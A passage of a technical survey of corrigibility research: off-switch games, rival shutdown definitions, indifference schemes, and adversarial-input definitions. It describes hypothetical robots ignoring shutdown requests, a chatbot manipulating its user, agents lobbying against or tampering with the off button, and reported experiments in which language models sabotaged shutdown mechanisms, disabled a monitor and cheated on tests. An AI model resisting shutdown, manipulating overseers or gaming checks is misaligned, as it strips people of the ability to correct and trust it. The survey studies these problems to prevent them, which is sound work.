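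If designers make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, it will often hand over decisions it should have made. In the paper's calculations, this reduced the value the robot produced for the human.

These calculations assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped both assumptions and showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. Two robots whose beliefs have different shapes will behave identically if those five numbers match, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the bell curve.

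Treating the two kinds of human error separately also changes the result. Suppose the human vetoes a share v of good actions and approves a share w of bad ones. In the example, waiting then earns 5(1 − v) − 4w, while acting without asking earns 1. If she never vetoes a good action, waiting always earns at least 1, even if she approves every bad one. If she never approves a bad action but vetoes more than 80% of the good ones, waiting earns less than 1. These incentives are backwards for a safety device, because the robot will bypass an overcautious supervisor who would have caught every bad action, but loses nothing by deferring to one who catches none.

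### More rounds, and the price of asking

The theorem assumes that there is a single decision and that asking the human carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with relaxing both assumptions.

In a game of 100 rounds, the robot can choose between two actions. The first is worth −1 each time and the second +1, but only the human knows this. The robot proposes the first action, and the human can reject it only by ordering the robot to switch off. If the robot obeys, the game ends and both of them get 0. The robot that best serves the human's utility function disobeys her, because if it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next one, they can collect +1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds.

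Lengthening the game makes the guarantee fail because, with only two messages, the human has to use one answer for two different instructions. Adding a third message, "wait", makes the guarantee hold again. It means that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on, so the human would use it to reject the first action. If she orders a shutdown instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth having, and it no longer has a reason to stay on.

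The repair still needs a rational human, and people are less likely to be rational in a long game because judging a plan with many steps and branches is much harder than judging one action. The robot could get around this by asking about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask many questions.

If each question lowers the robot's utility by c, waiting in the +10 or −8 example earns 5 − c, which beats acting as long as c is below 4. A robot that is 90% sure that U is +10 earns 8.2 by acting and 9 − c by waiting, so it acts without asking when c is above 0.8. For any c above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will act without asking.

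The robot's confidence also tends to grow as the game goes on, because every answer tells it more about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

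### A robot with the wrong model

All of this assumes that the robot's uncertainty is of the right kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game: a robot helps a human to maximise a utility function that only the human knows.)

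In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's actual value. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that makes it believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The robot does not know that such an error is possible.

A faulty robot ignores the human's orders because it prefers the risky action in both of the possibilities it considers, so learning from her which one is true doesn't change its choice. It takes the risky action even when she recommends the safe one or orders it to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of games, and she loses 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can gain at most 2 in each of the other 95%, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

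Carey compared this with a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts towards the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This only works while the robot can't avoid the situations in which the button is active. Otherwise, the faulty robot avoids them and the expected loss returns.

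A large reward for shutting down brings back the problem that Soares and colleagues found, because even a working robot switches itself off. If the reward equals what the robot would have expected to earn by carrying on, small differences in payoff determine whether the human can stop it. She still can if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but not if it brings some slight benefit, for instance because the button's hardware is useful for something else.

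Carey's game is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. He objects that people want an off switch mainly for cases where an assumption like this one fails. A programmer who could guarantee a flawless reward function and a flawless prior (the robot's beliefs before it observes anything) would hardly need one. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and argued for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

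Carey also examined a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues in 2017. Their robot obeys for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The check can miss this error because it uses the same categories as the model. The human always orders the good action, the robot counts every prediction as correct, and after the trial it performs the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the test and then never shut down.

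### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and more. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption but still assumed a perfectly rational human and correct beliefs. Their example is a person who wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help.

Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

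| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4 and modern code 5/4, for a total of 7/4. This is the most the two of them can achieve, so an assistant that serves her perfectly will sometimes act without permission. It does so because her veto, though rational given what she knows, is a bad guide to U. She would veto legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it doesn't.

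The extreme cases are reassuring. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal way to play in which it always waits, even if neither of them knows the full situation. If the assistant knows everything she knows, there is an optimal way to play in which it never waits. One would expect deference to increase steadily between these extremes as she learns more, but Garber and colleagues proved that it needn't. In their example there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

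| Her system | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the average payoff is 6/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and wait only for type B. She then refuses type B only on version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3. If the assistant still waited every time, she would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two, for an average of 7/6.

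Her extra knowledge is useful only for avoiding the crash worth −5. But she can identify that case only if she can infer from being asked that the code is type B. The assistant's decision to wait is now a signal, and it would carry no information if the assistant always waited.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But when its vocabulary is limited, adding a single message can, in some games, turn an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does. Garber and colleagues found the same observation results with a human who draws no conclusions from being asked, so those results do not depend on signalling.

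These optimal policies all maximize the human's average payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that they could still be a concern because the payoff function in a model may leave out some of what a person cares about. They leave open whether games like theirs are common in practice. The file-deletion game doesn't look very contrived, since each side has one ordinary piece of information that the other lacks. The examples in which more knowledge backfires are more sensitive to the exact numbers.

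### Listening is not deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 result about the value of information. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Asking the human seems to be a way of getting free evidence. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the comparison fails in two ways.

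The first assumption, which Good's theorem requires, is that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some well-known alternatives to expected utility give extra weight to bad outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer to avoid information because evidence can mislead. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer to avoid it. People might well want a cautious AI system to reason in one of these ways. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

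The second problem arises even if all of Good's assumptions hold. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright earns 40 on average, and asking first earns 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that her answer misrepresents what she wants with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself. Following her answer then earns 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. The robot in the earlier example tolerated errors of 44%, but Rob tolerates far fewer because it was nearly sure of the answer before it asked.

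At an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice earns about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding earns 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem guarantees only that hearing her answer before deciding does not lower Rob's expected payoff. Deferring also means giving up the option to overrule her, which the theorem does not cover. This made no difference in the original game, because a rational human with a clear channel never gave an answer that Rob would want to overrule.

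Neth accepts the objection that Rob is right to overrule Alice if her answers really are unreliable, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, because the robot would defer and learn. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

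### Putting the learning into the game

The versions so far take the robot's beliefs as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also models how the robot acquires them. The human first sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as "I prefer this recipe to that one". The robot fits a statistical model of her utility to the list and then decides whether to act, do nothing, or defer.

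The main result still holds after this change. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she is error-prone, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then it may not. The researchers also simulated 1,000 games with 30 noisy comparisons in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made relatively little difference.

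Penalising messages also changes the result when the human is rational. A robot that knows her utility exactly has nothing to gain or lose by asking her if there is no penalty, but it never asks if there is any penalty at all. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to remain in charge should not penalise the robot for asking questions.

The format of the comparisons can also matter if, as with the missing "wait" message, it rules out an answer the person needs to give. A person who cares about two conflicting things may be unable to rank some pairs of options. If she has to pick one anyway, she may choose differently on different days. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that the robot will then see her as irrational, although she has made no mistake. The robot may therefore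 not defer to her. Developers commonly collect forced choices of this kind when they train language models on human preferences.

### Will the guarantee transfer, or fail gracefully?

People make mistakes, answering questions takes up their time, AI systems know things that their users don't, and programmers get things wrong. Any one of these facts can stop an AI system from deferring, and a deployed system would face all of them together, so the theorem can seem irrelevant to real systems. Neth describes the problem as a dilemma, because strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees but may not hold for many AI agents, while little follows from weaker assumptions that cover more of them.

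Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The models weren't built to play the off-switch game, so these results are only indirect evidence about the theorem, not counterexamples to it. They show that systems that don't meet the theorem's conditions can't be assumed to defer.

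The other reading is that many of these failures are mild. In the 100-round game, the robot ignores the order to switch off, but instead of carrying out the action the human rejected, it does nothing and proposes something else. When questions are costly, the robot skips one only if it expects the answer to prevent less harm than the question costs. Few people would want a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. On this view, corrigibility should be a matter of degree, and the useful question is how much harm a "near-corrigible" robot could do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recorded a similar disagreement over whether the behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues had argued, or a bug, as Carey had.

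How mild a failure is depends mostly on whether the robot's beliefs are accurate. With accurate beliefs and a shared payoff, a robot that maximises expected utility stops deferring only when this makes the human better off on average. This applies to the toddler, the mug and the file-deletion game. Neth points out, however, that a single failure to defer could be irreversible. If the robot's beliefs are inaccurate, the human can be worse off even on average. In Carey's game, the faulty robot does what the human tried to forbid, causing a loss of 50, and the robot that confuses two actions can cause unlimited losses. The failure in the 100-round game is mild only if the robot is right that the human was just rejecting a proposal. If she pressed the switch because the robot was malfunctioning, she would not want it to continue for 99 more rounds.

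A graded definition would therefore be most useful if it limited the harm done by a robot whose model is wrong, but none of these calculations gives such a limit. An alternative is to require obedience directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Carey and Everitt's "shutdown instructability" does this, as does Nayebi's construction in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which ranks deference above the robot's task.

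## Rival definitions of corrigibility compared

Designers who require obedience directly no longer have to get the robot's beliefs right, but they must decide what counts as obedience. Carey and Everitt compare several definitions in the model behind their shutdown theorem. In that model, a policy can satisfy one definition and violate another, even though the definitions sound almost interchangeable in words. Changing a single clause makes some theorems false.

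### The chatbot under each definition

The main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Suppose the conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the user, and stopping is worth 0. The user knows which value the conversation has. (These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the expected utilities in Carey and Everitt.) Without manipulation, the user asks the chatbot to stop exactly when the conversation is worth −1. The chatbot can also manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they would otherwise request.

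Under the "respect-obey" policy, the chatbot obeys the user without manipulating them. Under "manipulate-invert", it manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they otherwise would, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so both policies stop the conversation exactly when it is harmful, and both have an expected utility of 1/2. A chatbot that manipulated the user and then obeyed would continue only the harmful conversations, for an expected utility of −1/2.

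The definitions to compare are:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system stops. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request and S = 0 means that the system and its subagents have stopped. The "do" means imposing the request from outside, even where the human would never have made it.
- Vigilance and caution: as in the shutdown theorem, the human asks whenever continuing is worse than stopping, and stopping leaves the human no worse than neutral on average.
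- Shutdown instructability: the system is obedient and cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant.
- Shutdown alignment: the system stops whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not the human asks.
- Non-obstruction: the human does at least as well as if the system had shut down, and this would remain true if the human's values and behaviour changed in any of a specified set of ways.

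| | Respect-obey | Manipulate-invert | Manipulate-obey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedient | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human is vigilant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cautious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown instructable | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown aligned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-obstructive | Yes | No | No |

A manipulated user can still count as vigilant, because vigilance depends on what the system will actually do. When the conversation is harmful, the manipulate-invert chatbot is about to stop anyway, so the user loses nothing by failing to ask it to.

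Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, but the converse is false because manipulate-invert is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt show that the converse nearly holds when the system is unsure what the human wants. If such a system is cautious, controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down, it can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and obeying the human's requests. This result doesn't apply to manipulate-invert because the chatbot can work out what the user wants from the distorted request.

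### Two guarantees that need different clauses

The shutdown theorem guarantees that a shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. Theorem 14 in the same paper concerns control. It states that a policy is non-obstructive under every vigilance-preserving change in the human's values and behaviour if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if it never turns a vigilant human into an inattentive one.

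One direction of the proof reuses the argument for the shutdown theorem. Changing what the human wants doesn't change how the system responds to a request, and the human is still vigilant by assumption. So the system still stops whenever stopping is better.

In the other direction, suppose the system would ignore a shutdown request in some situation. A human who makes the request there, and who suffers an enormous loss if the system keeps running, is vigilant because requesting shutdown never counts as a lapse. But this human would have been better off if the system had shut down. If the fault is instead a lack of vigilance, the proof attaches the loss to the situations where the human should have requested shutdown and didn't.

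Theorem 14 depends on the words "at least as well" in the definition of non-obstruction. If the definition required the human to do strictly better than under shutdown, the theorem would be false, because a system that always shuts down would be obedient and ensure vigilance but count as obstructive.

By Proposition 15, shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction, even under changes that preserve vigilance. As a counterexample, suppose the chatbot's user comes to care only about being obeyed, and loses 2 units of utility whenever the chatbot keeps running after a request to stop. The manipulate-invert chatbot does this half the time, so the user's expected utility is −1, whereas shutting down would give 0. Shutdown alignment fails here because it fits the system's behaviour to one particular set of values.

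A system can also be wrong about the effects of its own manipulation. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator wants one of three things, and an assistant that tries to maximise the operator's utility distorts the operator's report in a way it expects it can undo. If its model of the distortion is wrong, the operator's expected utility is −2/3. An assistant that leaves the report alone and follows it achieves 2/3 under both models.

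Two small changes to shutdown instructability show how differently the guarantees of benefit and non-obstruction behave.

The first is to require obedience only to requests that actually occur: P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. Suppose a chatbot's stop command is disconnected, but its user always enjoys the conversation and never asks it to stop. The chatbot meets this weaker requirement because it never disobeys an actual request. It is still beneficial, because the proof of benefit uses only the requests that a vigilant human actually makes. But it is obstructive, because it would keep talking if the user did ask it to stop.

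The second change drops the caution requirement. The indispensable system described earlier gives the human a utility of −10 if stopped and −5 if left running. It isn't beneficial, but it is non-obstructive, since −5 is better than −10.

| Change to the definition | Guarantee of benefit | Guarantee of non-obstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require obedience only to requests that occur | Holds | Fails |
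| Drop caution | Fails | Holds |
| Drop vigilance | Fails | Fails |

So a clause can be necessary for one guarantee and irrelevant to another. Someone who tested the first change only against the benefit theorem would conclude that it was harmless.

Shutdown instructability permits some manipulation, which Soares and colleagues' informal criteria rule out. For example, a system that cured cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were still better off overall. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this objection, but point out that Soares and colleagues' criteria refer to what an agent attempts. Formalising them would therefore require a theory of intention, whereas testers can check behaviour without looking inside the system.

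A more serious objection is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. The paper includes an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions, but designers could run it exactly only if they knew that function, and then they could build a system that maximised it directly. Approximations may still be enough. For example, AI advisers could keep the human informed by debating a plan's merits, and penalties on irreversible effects could encourage caution. But the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

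### Indifference to the shutdown request

Other proposals try to change the system's goals. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, compensates the agent for whatever it loses when a shutdown request arrives. Let R_N be its reward for the ordinary task and R_S a penalty for failing to stop after a request. Let H be the human's instruction, where H = 0 is a shutdown request and H = 1 is no request. When the agent first acts, the compensation makes it maximise E[R_N | H = 1], its expected task reward given no shutdown request. Causal indifference instead maximises E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)], so the agent prepares for both instructions, treating each as imposed from outside.

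Suppose the agent will build a helper. The task is worth 10 with an unstoppable helper and 9 with a stoppable one, and the penalty for continuing to run after a shutdown request is 100.

| | Unstoppable helper | Stoppable helper | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | Unstoppable |
| Causal indifference | 10 − 100 = −90 | 9 − 0 = 9 | Stoppable |

Under utility indifference, the compensation cancels the penalty. With an unstoppable helper, a request brings the agent a penalty of 100 and compensation of 110, so it ends up with 10, the same as if nobody had asked. In Carey and Everitt's theorems, utility indifference therefore works only if every first move the agent might favour leaves it able to obey, while causal indifference only needs some obedient policy to exist.

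The result flips in favor of the stoppable helper because the second term keeps the possibility of shutdown in the calculation. The usual description is that one method conditions on the instruction and the other intervenes on it, but these give identical numbers when the agent can't affect whether a request comes, as in this example.

Intervening is also well defined for requests that have no chance of occurring, so causal indifference can ensure full obedience, while utility indifference ensures only the weaker kind. Intervening also prevents the agent from inflating its average reward by influencing when the human requests shutdown. Suppose a task is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the agent can arrange for the human to request shutdown exactly when it is worth 0. The agent's average reward conditional on no request rises from 5 to 10, although the task has not improved. Under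 an intervention, the average stays at 5.

Neither method guarantees vigilance, so Carey and Everitt have to assume it. In their counterexample, the task reward itself favours manipulating the human, so both kinds of agent do so and then obey. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than it would be if the agent shut down.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) builds a similar compensation scheme into a "safety layer" and tests it on a simulated car factory. The agent normally makes ten cars per step. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while electric cars are always worth 1. By default, people press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can make one fewer car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the safety layer, the agent lobbies for a delay whenever it has any lobbying power. With the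 layer, it never lobbies and switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button.

But the agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it spends the last step before the press building a better petrol line that it will never use. If it can build a second petrol line run by a subagent, it is indifferent to whether that subagent can be stopped. Giving the agent only 90% of the compensation makes it choose a stoppable subagent, but also brings back a weak incentive to lobby.

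Holtman prefers to penalize the agent heavily if it would be unable to achieve a minimum score after the button press. This keeps full compensation and rules out the unstoppable petrol line. It doesn't rule out an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only complete cars.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button, without assuming that it maximises expected utility. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice changes only the probability of a press. If six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent a press when it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press when it prefers the outcome with one.

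The result depends mainly on a condition called Better Chances, under which an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher probability of getting X rather than Y. Under another condition, the agent does not mind tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare under Completeness. This condition says that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are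 ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other.

The Third Theorem shows that an agent willing to give up some utility now for more later will, in some cases, also give up utility now to control the button later. The utility an agent usually loses by tampering is therefore not always enough to deter it. The more patient the agent is, the more utility it will give up for this control. Patience also helps make an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and the risk of tampering.

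Thornley hopes to drop the completeness condition. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, meaning that a small improvement to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent could then lack a preference in all 36 pairs while still preferring more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, using a version of their signalling game in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown.

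Compensation schemes escape the theorems differently. They violate the condition that a preference between two options must not depend on what else is available.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train such agents. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds. Their training rewards them for choosing at random between short and long runs, and for collecting as many coins as possible in a run of either length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

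Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up a lot of reward. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a two-step run, or 4 if it first presses a button that extends the run to five steps. An ordinary agent extends the run and gets 4. A neutral agent does so half the time and averages 2.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that this is not what "usefulness" ordinarily means.

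Thorstad also questions whether the First Theorem describes the dangerous case. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between respecting the request and evading it, so the condition about not minding tampering is false.

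Thornley anticipated part of this objection and argued that developers can't be confident that training will produce an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough. Thorstad responds that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which needs its own argument. They disagree about what training is likely to produce, which the theorem can't settle.

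### Rewarding deference itself

In Nayebi's construction, the agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From highest weight to lowest, they reward asking permission before acting, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured by a version of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task. On the first score, the agent gets +1 for asking and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the other scores could make up for failing to ask.

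In a single round, the agent always asks, no matter what the human knows or how often the human makes mistakes. The reward for asking doesn't depend on the consequences, which avoids the odd results Garber and colleagues found when they varied who knew what.

But under the rules of the game, the agent switches off if it asks and the human says no. The theorem therefore proves that the agent asks, but assumes that it obeys the answer. Carey and Everitt treat obedience as a separate decision, which can go wrong.

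Asking permission doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a corrigible policy can be harmful and that a beneficial one can fail to be corrigible. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi's construction adds vigilance and caution as assumptions about the human and the game. Shutdown instructability instead requires the system to ensure vigilance.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to several rounds and to scores the agent has learned imperfectly. The probability that the agent ever acts without permission, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most ε × C × K. The term ε combines the errors in learning and planning, C grows as the safety margins between the weights shrink, and K grows with the number of rounds.

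The theorem's conditions are much more restrictive than they look. The discount factor, γ, is the value of a reward one round from now relative to the same reward today. Each margin must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task utility, B. One margin is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and W is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must discount future rewards heavily. Holtman's simulations use γ = 0.9. Even with γ = 0.05, K is about 540 billion after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are extremely small.

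The multi-round guarantee of benefit is weaker still. It requires the expected task utility to be at least B in every safe situation. Since B is the maximum, the utility has to equal B in all those situations, and the formula for the permitted error then gives 0. The single-round result doesn't have these problems, and its failure bound grows only in proportion to the errors.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) modifies the agent's existing goal instead of ranking several goals. The agent can refuse updates, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is the value that action would have under the original goal if the agent refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

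For example, suppose that reaching a target is worth 10. The direct route has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown request. A detour to a button that blocks requests costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
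| Button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Refusing shutdown ranks higher under the original goal, while taking the direct route and accepting shutdown ranks higher under the transformed one. Hudson proves that, for any goal that places no intrinsic value on its own preservation, the transformation produces a corrigible goal and doesn't reduce performance before someone requests an update.

This theorem uses a strict definition of a corrigible goal, under which guaranteeing that the goal would survive official updates, in any set of future situations, must never change which actions are best. A goal can meet this definition and still make an agent resist updates. For example, an agent might care only about the current step and receive a reward of 1 for refusing an update. Refusing is its best action with or without the guarantee, so the goal counts as corrigible even though the agent never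 accepts an update. The definition rules out resistance as a means of protecting the goal, but not resistance that the goal rewards directly. The transformation's bonus for accepting updates prevents this second kind of resistance, but the definition doesn't require such a bonus.

Hudson also tested the idea by describing the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, which fits the proofs that accepting correction and behaving well are separate properties.

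### Subagents and outside interference

Each of these guarantees has to cover the case where an agent builds other agents. Carey and Everitt include subagents in their definition of shutdown, so designers must decide which processes count as subagents and what it means to stop a system that has delegated its work or runs an electricity network.

The other constructions rely on assumptions. Nayebi's theorem assumes that every subagent inherits the same five scores. Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create uncorrectable agents, and penalises those actions. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers that they can stop and redirect, since the agents' own plans may change. This is plausible for many tasks, but the proof does not establish it.

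The button itself also needs protection. In Holtman's factory, the agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduces that step's production by 1%, is indifferent if production stays the same, and tampers if production rises by 1%. Hudson's transformation likewise gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking them doesn't leave it worse off, so designers have to ensure that interference leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

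Holtman's proof covers only "non-hostile" universes. The main constraint is that, in every situation, the agent's best available action leaves its reward function intact. Two other constraints require that neither the rewards nor the laws of physics depend on which of the relevant reward functions the agent holds. The reward functions in the paper easily meet the constraint on rewards, and a more complex version of the layer doesn't need the one on physics.

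The main constraint is harder to satisfy. If an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring, no design can keep it corrigible. In a more instructive example, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars in exchange for deleting the compensation rule. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then starts lobbying to delay the button press. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,006. But if the penalty is too high, the agent may divert a lot of resources to protecting itself from remote dangers such as meteorites, and anyone who threatens to alter its reward function can extort cars from it, even if the threat isn't very credible.

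## Theorems about adversarial inputs and hidden backdoors

Researchers who prove theorems about attacks on classifiers, which are programs that only assign labels, use at least three definitions of a successful attack. A classifier that is perfect under one definition can be the worst possible under another.

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a tabby cat that an image classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After the photo is altered in ways too small for people to notice, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

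### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let h(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, and let c(x) be the true label. The attacker replaces x with a nearby input x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare h(x′) with:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier changes its answer.
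- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The new answer is wrong for the original input.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new answer is wrong for the altered input.

Under each definition, the risk is the probability that an attacker starting from a random x can reach at least one successful x′, which may be x itself.

Parity is a simple task on which the three disagree. The inputs are strings of three bits, all equally likely, and the true label is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The attacker may flip one bit. The table compares a perfect classifier with one that always answers 0:

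| Definition | Risk of the perfect classifier | Risk of always answering 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | 1 | 1/2 |
| Error region | 0 | 1 |

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the perfect classifier's answer changes too. The first two definitions count this as a failure, although the new answer is correct. The constant classifier never changes its answer, but it mislabels the odd strings, which are half of the original strings, and the attacker can always reach an odd string.

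Under the corrupted-instance definition, no classifier has a lower risk than the constant one. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite labels, and the attacker can turn either into the other. A classifier's answer on the first string matches only one of the two labels, so at least one of the strings is vulnerable. The eight strings form four such pairs, so at least four strings are vulnerable. Training a classifier to minimise this risk could therefore produce one that ignores its input.

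The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original input and no change the attacker can make alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues think this can be realistic for images, since an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat. The second condition alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent.

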